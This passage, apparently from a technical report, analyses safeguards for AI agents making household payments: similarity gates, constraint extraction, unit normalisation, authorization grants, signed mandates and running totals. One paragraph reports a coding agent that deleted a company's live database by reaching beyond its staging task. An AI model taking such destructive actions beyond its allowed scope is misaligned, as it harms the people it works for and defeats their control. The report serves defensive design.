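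*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset from researchers at Google, can test whether a gate rejects a sentence with similar wording but a different meaning. It contains 108,463 sentence pairs with high word overlap, some with the same meaning and some with different meanings, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models trained on earlier data got fewer than 40% of the pairs right. Because all the pairs have similar wording, PAWS can't test whether a gate accepts a faithful restatement in new words.

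Frias's design covers both. Each original instruction, called an anchor, gets four variants, with the same or the opposite decision in close or distant wording. For the anchor "Pay Anna Keller at most 400 euros from the household account", they could be:

| | Close wording (overlap 0.69) | Distant wording (overlap 0.14) |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | Pay Anna Keller up to 400 euros from the household account | Keller's money comes out of household funds, with EUR 400 as the ceiling |
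| **Opposite decision** | Pay Anna Keller more than 400 euros from the household account | Keller's money comes out of household funds, with EUR 400 as the minimum |

Within each column, both variants have the same overlap with the anchor, so overlap can't explain a difference in their scores. The audit used 80 pairs, with ten anchors for each of two tasks. The tasks were to tell whether two hypotheses differ and whether a constraint survived a rewrite. No embedding model ran while the pairs were being made, so nobody could pick pairs for their scores. The overlap has to be matched deliberately. An earlier set that Frias wrote by hand failed its own check because the average overlaps were 0.72 and 0.52 when they should have been equal.

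A naive test compares the bottom-left cell with the top-right one. Frias ran that comparison with nine configurations of seven embedding models on both tasks. The AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 results and at most 0.040 in the other five. Frias also used these configurations to distinguish same from opposite decisions within each column, and the AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The drift guard's configuration scored 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other, about the same as guessing.

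The score of 0.000 would be a false description of the embedding models, because they do respond to meaning. At equal overlap, a reversal moved the embedding further than a restatement did in 29 of 36 comparisons. The score is less misleading as a forecast of a gate's performance, because rewrites in real use often have the same imbalance in wording. The AUROC was 0.267 on the guard's held-out set, where nobody had balanced the wording. A builder needs balanced pairs to find out whether the embedding separates the two decisions at all, and a sample of ordinary rewrites to find out how well the gate will perform.

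Differences in wording are an easily overlooked confounder. Frias at first treated it as a main finding that reversals moved embeddings less than restatements did in all 180 cases, but dropped the claim after a review showed that the reversals were closer in wording to the originals than the restatements were. Some of the earlier laboratory results on negation may have the same weakness, since a negated sentence keeps the original's words and a paraphrase often doesn't.

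### What the best embeddings can do

Two configurations in the audit, using the embedding models bge and mxbai, did well at distinguishing a complete reversal from a paraphrase with equally close wording, which is the comparison that matters most to a gate. Their AUROCs were between 0.79 and 0.90 across the two tasks, which is good evidence that embeddings can represent a reversal. However, with only ten pairs per cell, the 95% interval around the best figure runs from 0.73 to 1.00, and a single annotator labelled the pairs.

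A larger test was less favourable. In *Computation Over Geometry*, Deng (2026) tested 19 embedding models on 900 pairs from a later version of PAWS, with paraphrases and non-paraphrases matched for overlap. Typical models scored between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best scored 0.70. The tests differ in what they change. Many PAWS pairs swap two words, so both sentences can contain exactly the same words, whereas a reversal such as "withhold" to "administer" introduces a new one. Swapping the accounts in a transfer from household to savings is more like the change in a PAWS pair, so the lower figures are the safer guide for destinations.

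Even a good AUROC does not give a builder a usable threshold. In Frias's results, the best threshold for close wording differed from the best one for distant wording by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Suppose the best threshold is 0.92 for close pairs and 0.66 for distant ones. A gate set at 0.92 would stop most faithful restatements in new words, and a gate set at 0.66 would pass most reversals that keep the original words. The gate can't apply the right threshold to each pair because it doesn't measure how much the wording overlaps.

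Frias tried five thresholds, taken from software and vendors' advice, with every configuration on both tasks. Balanced accuracy ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525. On the same texts, the answer grader at its default setting accepted 42.5% to 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model, and the duplicate filter dropped a disagreeing document 20% to 90% of the time.

### Repairs that did not hold up

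Frias tested three repairs that a developer might try. The first replaced the embedding model with mxbai. The second kept the model but corrected for word overlap by fitting a formula that combines the cosine and the Jaccard index. The third used a natural language inference model, which processes two texts together and predicts whether one implies or contradicts the other. Frias fitted all the settings for the first two repairs on the balanced pairs and left them unchanged for the drift guard's two sets.

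| Repair | Development set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
| Better embedding model | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Correction for word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Natural language inference model (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

A value of 0.5 is chance level in every row. Frias had predicted that the overlap correction would pass, but it failed, apparently because the relation between wording and meaning changed with the author. The faithful rewrites in the development set had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, so low overlap was a useful sign of faithfulness. In the held-out set, their overlaps ranged from 0.06 to 0.79.

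Chance could explain part of the drop because the sets are small. The development set has only five faithful rewrites, so a different decision on one of them would change the balanced accuracy by 0.10. For the inference model, the 95% interval on the held-out set runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model may have modest skill. Neither result would justify deploying the repair, but they don't prove that such repairs can't work.

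Larger studies found that some cross-encoders, which read both texts together and return one score, do better than embedding models, within limits. On Deng's overlap-matched pairs, BGE-reranker-large scored 0.94, far above any embedding model. Other cross-encoders, trained to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search, scored between 0.55 and 0.64. Xin and Abouelseoud used a search-trained cross-encoder to check a semantic cache's doubtful matches. At equal error rates, it raised the share of chatbot queries the cache could answer by 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points, but on search queries it did worse than a plain threshold at five of six settings.

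Cross-encoders retrained on examples from the cache's own traffic beat the plain threshold at all 18 settings across three datasets, in tests on requests that came later than the training examples. Training took 11,271 labelled examples for the chatbot queries and 60,398 for the search queries. But retraining made the results worse on customer-support messages spanning several years, where the share of correct matches drifted over time.

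Developers can also retrain the embedding model. Deng trained three models on PAWS, and their scores on matched PAWS pairs rose to between 0.87 and 0.93. On duplicate questions from another website, their scores fell from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74. A developer who tested only on PAWS would have missed this drop.

### A test for the household instruction

Someone who wants to use a similarity gate on the household payments can apply the same design at small scale. The test needs anchors for each kind of constraint, because success on one says little about the others. The cap already has its four variants above. These cover the payee, the source account and the approval rule:

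| Anchor | Close, same | Close, opposite | Distant, same | Distant, opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Anna Keller's March invoice | Settle Anna Keller's March invoice | Pay Anna Kessler's March invoice | Send Keller the sum she billed for March | Send Kessler the sum she billed for March |
| Pay only from the household account | Pay solely from the household account | Pay only from the savings account | Debit household funds exclusively | Spare household funds entirely |
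| Ask me before anything above 250 | Ask me before anything over 250 | Ask me after anything above 250 | Payments exceeding EUR 250 need my consent first | Payments exceeding EUR 250 need no consent first |

In each row, the two close variants have equal overlap with the anchor, and so do the two distant ones. Every anchor also appears in all four cells, so a model can't score well by recognising which anchors tend to come with violations.

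The test should use the same configuration as the deployed gate, including any text the system adds before embedding and any shortening of the vectors. The test texts should also be about as long as the ones the gate will compare. In ALEE, accuracy fell by about 16% from single sentences to paragraphs, although each altered paragraph contained only one changed sentence. If the gate will compare whole conversations or plans, the test should embed each variant as part of one.

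The AUROC within each column shows whether the embedding separates the decisions. The shares of violations stopped and faithful texts passed at the deployed threshold show whether the gate separates them. A dozen pairs are enough to reveal a gate that performs as badly as the drift guard, but showing that a gate is good takes many more. To claim with 95% confidence that it stops at least 95% of wrong payees, a builder would need 59 independent cases with no misses, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05. Making the same claim for amounts, accounts and approvals would take another 59 cases each.

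Somebody else should then write a second set from the list of constraints, without seeing the first set, its scores or the threshold. In Frias's test, a language model in a separate session wrote this held-out set, but a person who had no part in building the gate would be a stronger check. The builder has to fix the threshold before opening the second set, because adjusting the gate afterwards turns that set into development data. The last step is to label a sample of the agent's real rewrites by hand, which shows how often close reversals and distant restatements occur in practice.

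If the AUROC within the columns is near 0.5, no threshold will make the gate work, and the remaining options are a different model or a different kind of check. If the AUROC within the columns is high but the gate still fails at its threshold, the score may be useful as one input to a larger decision. A gate that passes on both sets can be trusted only for the kinds of change and the lengths of text in those sets.

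Frias advises treating a cosine threshold as a test of wording and never relying on it alone where two texts have to agree on a decision. Under that rule, a gate could flag an off-topic action for review, but it should not approve a payment, even if it has tested well. AWS similarly recommends that users of its cache combine the similarity score with filters on numbers and labels such as product identifiers.

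## Extracting constraints and putting values in standard form

A program can compare a payment's amount, payee and account with the user's instruction if both are in the same form. The tool call already has named arguments, but the instruction is a sentence, so the checker first has to turn it into fields. Mistakes at this stage affect every later check. If the instruction sets a cap of 400 euros and the checker records 4,000, it will allow a payment of 4,000.

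### From a sentence to a record

The first step is to split the instruction into single conditions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* contains a usable prompt for this, written for Claude Sonnet 5 to find constraints in coding sessions. It requires the model to list only conditions that the user stated explicitly, split compound instructions into single ones, quote the source of each, and leave out the main task. Leaving out the main task would be a mistake in a payment checker, because "Pay Anna Keller's March invoice" is the main task and the only place where the payee and the invoice appear.

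The extractor then sets aside conditions that can't be checked. *InferPriv* (2026) keeps a constraint only if the text directly supports it, it rules out at least one possible plan, and people can judge objectively whether a plan meets it. "Be sensible about the price" fails the last test, so the checker should ask the user for a figure.

Besides a comparison, value, unit and scope, each remaining constraint gets an action and an object, which identify what it limits, and a source phrase. The source phrase is an exact copy of the user's words, so a simple text search can confirm that the extractor didn't invent it. Ordinary code then converts the values and looks up the identifiers. For the household instruction, with invented identifiers, the full record is:

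| Action | Object | Comparison | Value | Unit | Scope | Source phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Payee | is | C-017 | contact ID | This task | "Anna Keller's" |
| Pay | Invoice | is | INV-0326 | invoice ID | This task | "March invoice" |
| Pay | Amount | ≤ | 400.00 | EUR | This invoice, in total | "at most 400 euros" |
| Pay | Source account | is | A-01 | account ID | This task | "from the household account" |
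| Pay without asking | Amount | ≤ | 250.00 | EUR (inferred) | This invoice, in total (inferred) | "Ask me before anything above 250" |
| Any | Account | is not | A-02 | account ID | This task | "Do not touch savings" |

The fifth row restates the requirement to ask as a limit on paying without asking, so the checker can test it the same way as the cap. The user gave no currency for the 250, so the extractor took it from the previous sentence. The record marks such fields as inferred so the user can correct them.

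The table has no row requiring the payment to match the invoice amount, because the user didn't state that requirement. It applies to every invoice payment, so it belongs in the standing rules for the payment tool.

### Quantities

"Four hundred euros", "€400" and "EUR 400.00" should all become the value 400.00 with the code EUR. The program should store the value as an exact decimal or as whole cents, since the default number format in many programming languages can't represent 0.10 exactly. Most number words follow a simple grammar, but "two fifty" can mean 2.50 or 250. "Dollars" may be American, Canadian or Australian, so the unit field needs a three-letter currency code.

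A range becomes two constraints, so "between 200 and 300 euros" gives a minimum and a maximum. "Up to 400" includes 400, while "under 400" excludes it. "About 400" sets no exact limit, so it is safer to treat 400 as the cap and have the agent ask the user about anything above it. If the developer instead allows 5% either way, the agent could spend 420 euros on the developer's authority rather than the user's.

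"At most 50 euros for taxis" could apply to each ride or to the whole trip. A limit on a total also requires the checker to add up earlier payments.

A bill may also be in a different currency from the cap. Suppose Anna's invoice is for 380 Swiss francs and a franc costs 1.06 euros. A check on the bare numbers passes the payment, because 380 is less than 400. A unit check finds CHF on one side and EUR on the other, and has the amount converted before any comparison:

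$$380 \times 1.06 = 402.80$$

The check then rejects the payment because it is 2.80 euros over the cap. The record should include the exchange rate and the time of that rate, because at a rate of 1.05 the same invoice would come to 399 euros and pass.

A misread separator can change an amount by a factor of 1,000, the size of error that Branch suspected in the Lobstar transfer. In German, "1.250 euros" means one thousand two hundred and fifty, but a program set to English number formats reads it as 1.25. If this happened with Anna's invoice, the agent would pay her 1.25 euros. Neither the cap nor the approval threshold would stop the payment, because they catch only amounts that are too high.

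A check on the number of decimal places catches this error. Euro amounts have two, so three digits after the only separator are suspicious. The checker shouldn't assume that the point marks thousands, because a spreadsheet may export 240 euros as "240.000". Another line on the invoice, such as "89,50", would show that the comma is the decimal mark. The amount is then 1,250 euros, and the cap check blocks it. The cap check alone catches the opposite mistake, reading "240.000" as 240,000 euros.

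### People, places and servers

Frankfurt am Main and Frankfurt (Oder) are nearly 500 kilometres apart, and people call both Frankfurt. Their official German municipality keys are 06412000 and 12053000. If a user asks for a hotel "in Frankfurt", the checker needs a postcode, a meeting address or an answer from the user to determine which city the user means. It should then store that city's key and compare every booking with it.

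Embedding similarity is a poor way to make this choice. Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), in *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, had five embedding models match place names in news and encyclopaedia texts to a directory of about 51,000 places. The highest accuracy for finding the right country was 70%, which rose to 91% when the directory was searched level by level, from countries down to cities. But with either method, no model chose a place within 161 kilometres of the correct one more than 56% of the time. One model, given a query about Australia, ranked Austria among the ten closest entries. Finding the right country also would not distinguish the two Frankfurts, since both are in Germany.

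A language model that can search a directory and use the surrounding text does better. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (Cafferata, Demarco et al., 2026) compared such an agent with a rule-based matcher on 969 place names in humanitarian reports. An answer counted as correct only if it was the exact entry in GeoNames, a public directory. The agent's precision (the share of its answers that were right) was 0.88 and its recall (the share of the correct entries that it found) was 0.79, compared with 0.69 and 0.59 for the matcher. The matcher placed "central Mediterranean" in the Philippine city of Davao, perhaps because GeoNames lists "central" as another name for Davao. The agent is accurate enough to suggest a place to the user, but 12% of its answers were wrong, so the user should confirm the place before anything ships.

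Full street addresses narrow the search, but real ones contain suite numbers, repeated towns and stray characters. Gaere and von Wangenheim (2026), in *MESSY STREETS*, sent 1,000 addresses copied from websites to twelve geocoders, services that turn addresses into coordinates. Google Maps put 88.3% in the right map cell, an area of about 1.2 by 0.6 kilometres, and the open-source Nominatim put 55.6%. Google Maps returned a wrong cell for 11.7% of addresses and Nominatim for 12.6%, so nearly all of the gap came from the 31.8% for which Nominatim returned nothing. An empty result is less dangerous for a checker than a wrong one, because it can prompt a question.

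The same problem comes up in an address book with two Anna Kellers, one a designer and the other a cousin. An exact match on the name finds both. The invoice can help identify the right one if its bank account number matches one the user saved earlier for the designer. A new account number doesn't help, since anyone can put one on an invoice.

The server environment named in an agent's plan can be different from the one its action affects. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent had been doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* quotes the agent's explanation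 that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume, a unit of storage, would affect only staging. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach across environments. A check for the word "staging" in the agent's plan would have passed this deletion. The checker has to take the volume's identifier from the call and check the hosting provider's records to see which environments use that volume.

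The checker has to compare identifiers rather than names. Two people can be called Anna Keller, so a text comparison would approve a payment to the wrong one. It would also block a correct payment to "A. Keller". Identifiers can be tested for exact equality once the checker has removed differences in form, such as the spaces in a bank account number or a ".." in a file path. The checker also has to look up the identifiers itself. If the agent supplies the identifier for "Anna Keller" and then uses it in the payment, the two will match even if the agent chose the wrong person.

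### How accurate the extractors are

Patterns and grammars are the oldest method. Quantulum3 and Microsoft's Recognizers-Text, both open source, find quantities with regular expressions, which are text patterns such as "digits followed by a currency name". *CQE* (2023) notes that Recognizers-Text works in ten languages but handles only a few kinds of quantity, including currencies and percentages. Such programs make repeatable errors, so a developer can find and fix the faulty pattern. They can also beat small language models on narrow tasks. In *Balancing Natural Language Processing Accuracy and Normalisation in Extracting Medical Insights* (2025), patterns extracted patients' age and sex from medical notes more accurately than Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. Those models are far weaker than current ones, so the result may not hold today.

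Dedicated recognisers are models trained to mark one kind of phrase. Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions*, trained one to find medical tests and times in doctors' notes and to link each test to its time. A fixed rule then did the arithmetic, turning "in five weeks" into 35 days. They scored the pairs of test and date with F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

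$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The combined system scored 0.997 on notes with kinds of test it had seen in training and 0.986 on notes with kinds it hadn't. Two language models that wrote the dates directly, GPT-4o-mini and a version of Llama 3 8B trained on the same notes, scored between 0.51 and 0.57. They nearly always named the right test but got the date wrong. For example, GPT-4o-mini turned "in approximately two months" into a date 304 days in the past.

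The gap probably overstates the advantage of rules. The correct answers and the rule both count every month as 30 days, so a model that gave the true calendar date ten months ahead would be marked wrong. The notes were also synthetic. When Laufer and colleagues examined 20 real ones, only 19 of 48 follow-up items fitted the system's fixed list of tests. Still, other evidence suggests that language models handle dates poorly. In *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (2025), six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an average of 0.62 at finding time expressions and converting them into a formal notation.

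Dedicated recognisers and language models find place names at similar rates. Cafferata and colleagues counted how many places each system found at least in part. A ready-made recogniser from the spaCy software library found 94%, and GPT-5 found 99%. The output format made a large difference for GPT-4o, which found 86% when it listed the places and 96% when it copied out the text with the places marked. The second format also produced more false finds. The reference answers somewhat favour GPT-4o and spaCy, because annotators used those two systems' outputs to help correct the answers.

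The third method is to have a language model fill in a schema, a fixed list of named fields with a type for each. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. The output nearly always had the right form, but the best model got only 83.0% of the values exactly right on ordinary text. The best result on meeting transcripts was 23.7%. Across all sources, GPT-5.4 supplied 98.8% of the required fields but got 79.8% of the values right, and fewer than half of its responses were entirely correct.

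The models would do better on a short payment instruction than these figures suggest. Many questions required the model to combine facts from several passages, and "United States" counted as wrong where the answer was "American". The tests also used models that newer ones have since overtaken, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. But the difference between form and content matters for any checker, because a number in the amount field can be correctly formatted and still be wrong.

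A schema can require a value in every field, but it can't ensure that the model creates a record for every constraint. The best figures on missing constraints come from Wang and colleagues, who placed a constraint in conversations of about 100,000 tokens. Software-generated summaries of the conversations kept only 17% of the constraints on average. A separate extractor kept between 90.3% and 95.1% by having a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message on its own and copy any constraint into a list.

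Even the higher of these rates leaves a sizeable risk for an instruction with several constraints. If an extractor keeps 95% of constraints and its misses are independent, it captures all six rows of the household record with probability

$$0.95^6\approx 0.74$$

A short instruction should be easier than a long conversation, so the real figure may be higher. A missing row is still the worst extraction error, because the checker passes every action the row would have stopped. One safeguard is to search the instruction for numbers, names and words such as "not", "only" and "before", and confirm that each appears in some row's source phrase. Another is to show the finished record to the user before the agent starts.

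A payment checker needs to be tested for the accuracy of each field on users' own instructions, and none of these tests measures exactly that. *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI* (2026), a review of quantity extraction in medicine, likewise finds that field-level accuracy needs broader testing. For now, the results favour using a language model to find and separate the phrases, and ordinary code to do the arithmetic and lookups.

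### When equal amounts look different

Normalisation also matters when a trained model makes the comparison. In *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, Zhang (2026) tested six ready-made neural fact-checkers, which compare a summary with its source sentence, on 1,500 pairs in five classes: correct, wrong unit, wrong scale (a value at least ten times too large or too small), wrong relation, and unsupported claim. All six scored zero on wrong scale. Training one of them, a small model called ModernBERT, on examples of the task raised its average F1 over the five classes from 0.275 to 0.899.

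The trained model still often failed to recognise equivalent quantities. When Zhang rewrote quantities in correct summaries in an equivalent form, for example 95 °C as 368.15 K, the model accepted only 36.5% of 181 rewrites and labelled most of the others as errors of scale. A payment checker that made the same mistake could wrongly refuse a payment of 24,000 cents because the instruction gives the amount as 240 euros.

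Zhang corrected this with a symbolic program, one that follows explicit rules, in this case a table of unit definitions. The program took correct pairs from the training data, converted the quantity in the summary to an equivalent one, and added the result as a new correct pair. After training on these pairs, the model accepted 98.2% of the rewrites, while its average F1 stayed about the same at 0.902. The same code produced the training and test rewrites, so the 98.2% applies to kinds of conversion the model had been trained on. On a separate collection of scientific claims, F1 rose from 0.791 to 0.828.

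Using the rules during checking didn't help. Combining the scores of the model and the rule program gave an F1 of 0.895, slightly below the model alone. Training the model on labels from the rule program reduced F1 to 0.622, and adding more of these labels lowered it further.

This is weak evidence against using rules for payments, because the rule program had a harder task than a payment check would. The program itself accepted only 48.1% of the equivalent rewrites, although its unit table can convert them, presumably because it often failed to find the quantities in the two sentences or to pair them correctly. A tool call supplies the amount and currency as separate arguments, so a payment check has to find them only in the instructions. However, the check should not copy Zhang's rule that values within 1% of each other are equal, which would allow a payment of 404 euros under a cap of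 400.

### Missing and ambiguous fields

If a field is empty or has two possible values, the checker can ask the user, apply the narrowest reading, or refuse. The narrowest reading works when everything it permits is also permitted under the other reading. For example, applying the 250-euro threshold to the whole invoice is stricter than applying it to each transfer, and the worst result is an unnecessary question. This doesn't work for the two Anna Kellers, because a transfer to one isn't permitted if the user meant the other. In that case the checker has to ask, and refuse if the user can't be reached.

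The checker should ask for clarification only if the answer could change the outcome. It should ask about a missing payee before the agent starts, but it can often leave a vague limit until it knows the amount. For example, if the limit is "about 400" euros and the invoice is for 180, the checker doesn't need an exact limit.

In *GIST-CMTF*, Suresh Babu and Shukla (2026) tested a system that decides when to ask the user for clarification. It builds on an earlier method, CMTF, which shows an agent only the next tool it needs to reach a given goal. GIST-CMTF first lists the goals a request could have, with a confidence score for each. For "take care of this email", these might include summarising it, replying to it and archiving it. If the top score is too low or too close to the second, the system asks the user to clarify. It can also check for missing information.

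The test covered 120 tasks and seven language models. GIST-CMTF completed 97.0% of runs, compared with 80.1% for a version that always accepted the most likely goal. The share of runs that carried out the wrong goal fell from 19.4% to 2.5%. Nearly all of this improvement came from requests with several possible goals, where success rose from 52.9% to 97.5%.

On the 30 tasks that left out information, such as the recipient or the file to share, GIST-CMTF did no better than a simpler version that always accepted the most likely goal. GIST-CMTF asked a question in 81.0% of runs and succeeded in 98.6%, while the simpler version asked in 66.2% and succeeded in 99.5%. Both versions record which inputs each tool needs, which probably explains why the simpler one did so well. For a payment checker, this suggests that a list of required fields is enough to detect a missing payee or currency, and that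 inferring goals is useful mainly when the instruction's verb is vague.

Asking more often also has drawbacks. When the request was clear, GIST-CMTF asked needless questions in 16.8% of runs and had a success rate of 94.6%, compared with 98.9% for a method that chose the goal whose description was most similar to the request. The tools were simulated, and the system represented a missing recipient as a condition that a question could resolve. The test therefore measured whether the agent obtained a recipient, which is easier than choosing the right person among several named Anna Keller.

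## Recording limits of authority and approvals

A payment can match every field of the household record and still be forbidden. Suppose a call pays Anna Keller 240 euros from the household account. The checker should allow it if the user gave the instruction and the agent has paid nothing so far. It should refuse the same call if the request came from an e-mail from Anna, if the user has since withdrawn the instruction, or if the agent paid the invoice yesterday.

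The call's text is the same in all these cases, so reading it more cleverly wouldn't help. In *Cognitive Admission Control*, He and Yu (2026) prove, for agents that operate servers and databases, that a check gives the same answer in any two situations it can't distinguish, even when a necessary condition holds in only one. The checker therefore needs a record of who permitted what and how much of that permission the agent has used.

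### The fields of a grant

A grant is a record of what one person permits one agent to do. With the identifiers from the extracted constraints, plus invented ones for the user and the agent, the household grant is:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Who grants | U-01, the account holder |
| To which agent | Household agent, identified by key K-7 |
| Action | Pay |
| On what | Invoice INV-0326, to payee C-017, from account A-01 |
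| Limit per payment | EUR 400.00 |
| Total limit | EUR 400.00 for this invoice |
| Expiry | 14 April 2026 (proposed by the checker) |
| Needs fresh approval | Any payment that takes the invoice total above EUR 250.00 |
| Paid or pending | EUR 0.00 |

The user set no separate limit per payment, so the total is also the limit for any single payment. The user also gave no expiry date, so a payment of 240 euros would leave 160 euros available indefinitely for a second payment on the same invoice.

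The grant doesn't list the savings account because a grant permits only what it lists. The checker should still keep the ban in its list of constraints, in case another grant covers that account.

The checker has to read the agent's permissions at the moment of payment. In He and Yu's simulated tests, a check that relied on an earlier copy of the permissions allowed an action after the agent had lost its authority.

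A standard format for such records exists. OAuth, the framework behind many "allow this app to use your account" screens, traditionally expresses permission as short labels, such as read access to a profile. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) adds structured fields. Its main example authorises a transfer of 123.50 euros to a named creditor at a specified account number. The document, also known as RFC 9396, has been a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force since May 2023.

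A server that follows RFC 9396 must refuse a request with an unknown field. If a developer misspells a spending limit as "max_ammount", the request fails, whereas a server that ignores unknown fields might grant unlimited spending.

Combining permissions in one record can grant more than the user meant. In an example from Lodderstedt and colleagues, a record that lists "read" and "write" along with "contacts" and "photos" permits all four combinations. To allow only reading contacts and writing photos, the application has to send two records. A payment format with the same rule would need separate records for "pay Anna from the household account" and "pay the landlord from savings", because a combined record would also let the agent pay Anna from savings.

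RFC 9396 lets each service decide what most fields mean, so there is no standard way to test whether one grant is narrower than another. For example, write access includes read access in some services but not in others. Two Internet-Drafts, which are proposals and not standards, address other gaps. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes an error message that identifies what an application's authorisation lacks. *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) adds fields for the agent's identity, its task, its limits and any required human oversight. The February version of Cruz's draft was set to expire on 6 August 2026.

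### Tying an approval to one amount and one payee

If Anna's invoice is for 320 euros, the grant requires the user's approval. A bare "yes" is not enough, because the agent could apply it to a different payment. EU law already addresses the same problem in online banking.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets rules for strong customer authentication, in which customers prove their identity with at least two of three things: something they know, something they have, and something they are. This produces an authentication code that the bank may accept only once. For online payments, Article 5 also requires dynamic linking. The bank must show the payer the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. Changing either one invalidates the code. The consolidated text of 12 September 2023, which includes amendments from 2022 and 2023, keeps Article 5's original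 wording.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a technique, and the European Banking Authority has confirmed that the payer's own device need not compute the code. One common approach uses a secret key $k$ that the agent cannot access:

$$c=\mathrm{MAC}_k(\text{amount},\ \text{payee},\ \text{nonce})$$

An approval can include a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that nobody can feasibly compute without the secret key. The code also covers a nonce, a number used only once, so two approvals of the same payment get different codes. When the payment request arrives, the bank recomputes the code from its amount and payee. If the agent has changed the amount from 320 to 3,200 or the payee from Keller to Kessler, the codes don't match and the bank refuses the payment.

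A household checker should include more fields in its code than the law requires. Article 5 doesn't mention the source account or the invoice, so a code that covers only the amount and payee would still match if Anna's 320 euros came from savings instead of the approved account. When several payments are approved together, the regulation ties the code to the total and the list of payees. Taken literally, this would let someone swap the amounts in a batch that pays Anna 320 euros and the gardener 80. Including each payee's amount in the code prevents this.

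### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Dynamic linking relies on the payer being present to approve the exact payment. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, also covers payments that an agent makes while the user is away. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the current version is 0.2. The project has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, where two working groups are continuing to standardise it.

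*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the AP2 specification, describes two kinds of signed permission, called mandates. A closed mandate authorises one specific purchase, and an open mandate sets conditions for a later one. If the user is present, the agent assembles the purchase, and a separate screen shows it to the user and signs the closed mandate after the user agrees. If the user will be away, that screen signs an open mandate containing the agent's public key. The agent later finds a purchase, signs a closed mandate with the matching private key, and presents both mandates. The party that supplies the payment credentials then checks the closed mandate against every condition in the open one. The specification recommends the shortest expiry that still lets the agent finish the task.

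AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires the verifier to treat any condition it doesn't recognise as failed. A new kind of condition can therefore cause an older verifier to reject a purchase, but the verifier can't skip the condition.

The household grant only partly fits this format. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines conditions for the amount, payee, payment instrument, date, recurrence and total budget, but none for asking the user above a set amount. The nearest equivalent is an open mandate for Anna, the household account and at most 250 euros. For a larger payment, the agent would need a closed mandate from the user. The cap of 400 euros would then exist only in the checker's own record, unless a developer defined a new condition for it. AP2 also requires the seller to sign the purchase details electronically, which a freelancer who e-mails an invoice is unlikely to do.

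### Running totals

Suppose the agent pays Anna's invoice in three instalments of 150 euros. Each is below 250 euros, but together they total 450. Let $s$ be the amount already paid or pending and $a$ the new payment. The household grant allows the payment if $s+a\le 250$, requires approval if $250<s+a\le 400$, and forbids it if $s+a>400$.

| Payment | Total afterwards | Limit of 250 on each payment only | Household grant |
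|---|---|---|---|
| First 150 euros | 150 | Allow | Allow |
| Second 150 euros | 300 | Allow | Ask |
| Third 150 euros | 450 | Allow | Refuse |

A check against a spending limit has to include the new payment in the total. AP2's budget condition does this, but a rule in the EU regulation counts only previous payments. Banks may skip strong authentication for an online payment of up to 30 euros if the previous payments since the last authentication total no more than 100 euros, so a customer who has spent exactly 100 euros can spend another 30. The same wording in the household grant would allow the third instalment, because the previous two total only 300 euros. The EU rule also lets banks limit the number of previous payments to five instead of limiting their total. A customer could then make six payments of 30 euros, or 180 euros in total, before having to authenticate again.

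If the agent sends two payments of 240 euros at the same time, both checks may read a total of zero and allow them, and Anna gets 480 euros. The checker has to test the total and reserve the amount in a single step, so that the second check counts the first 240 euros as pending. The checker releases the reservation only when the bank confirms that the payment failed.

A total also needs a clear scope. Dakota, a payments company, offers grants in which each payee has a separate budget. If two payees have budgets of 400 euros each, the agent can spend 800 euros, and adding a third with the same budget raises this to 1,200 without changing the existing budgets. Dakota therefore requires an overall ceiling, on either the amount or the number of payments, before a customer can add a payee. Replacing a payee counts as adding one, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

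AP2 is also unclear about units. Its payment amounts are whole numbers of cents, and its definition of the amount range uses cents too, but the example beside that definition gives a maximum of 100.50. The budget is defined only as a "number", with 1000.00 as the example. If a developer takes the budget to be in cents and writes 100000 for a limit of 1,000 dollars, a verifier that works in dollars would allow 100,000 dollars. Until the standard specifies the units clearly, a builder should test a payment one cent above each limit.

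### One approval, one attempt

An approval for 320 euros should authorise one attempt to pay 320 euros. If it remains valid afterwards, the agent can pay the same invoice again. Dynamic linking alone wouldn't prevent this, because the amount and payee are unchanged. It can easily happen by accident, since software often repeats a request when it gets no response.

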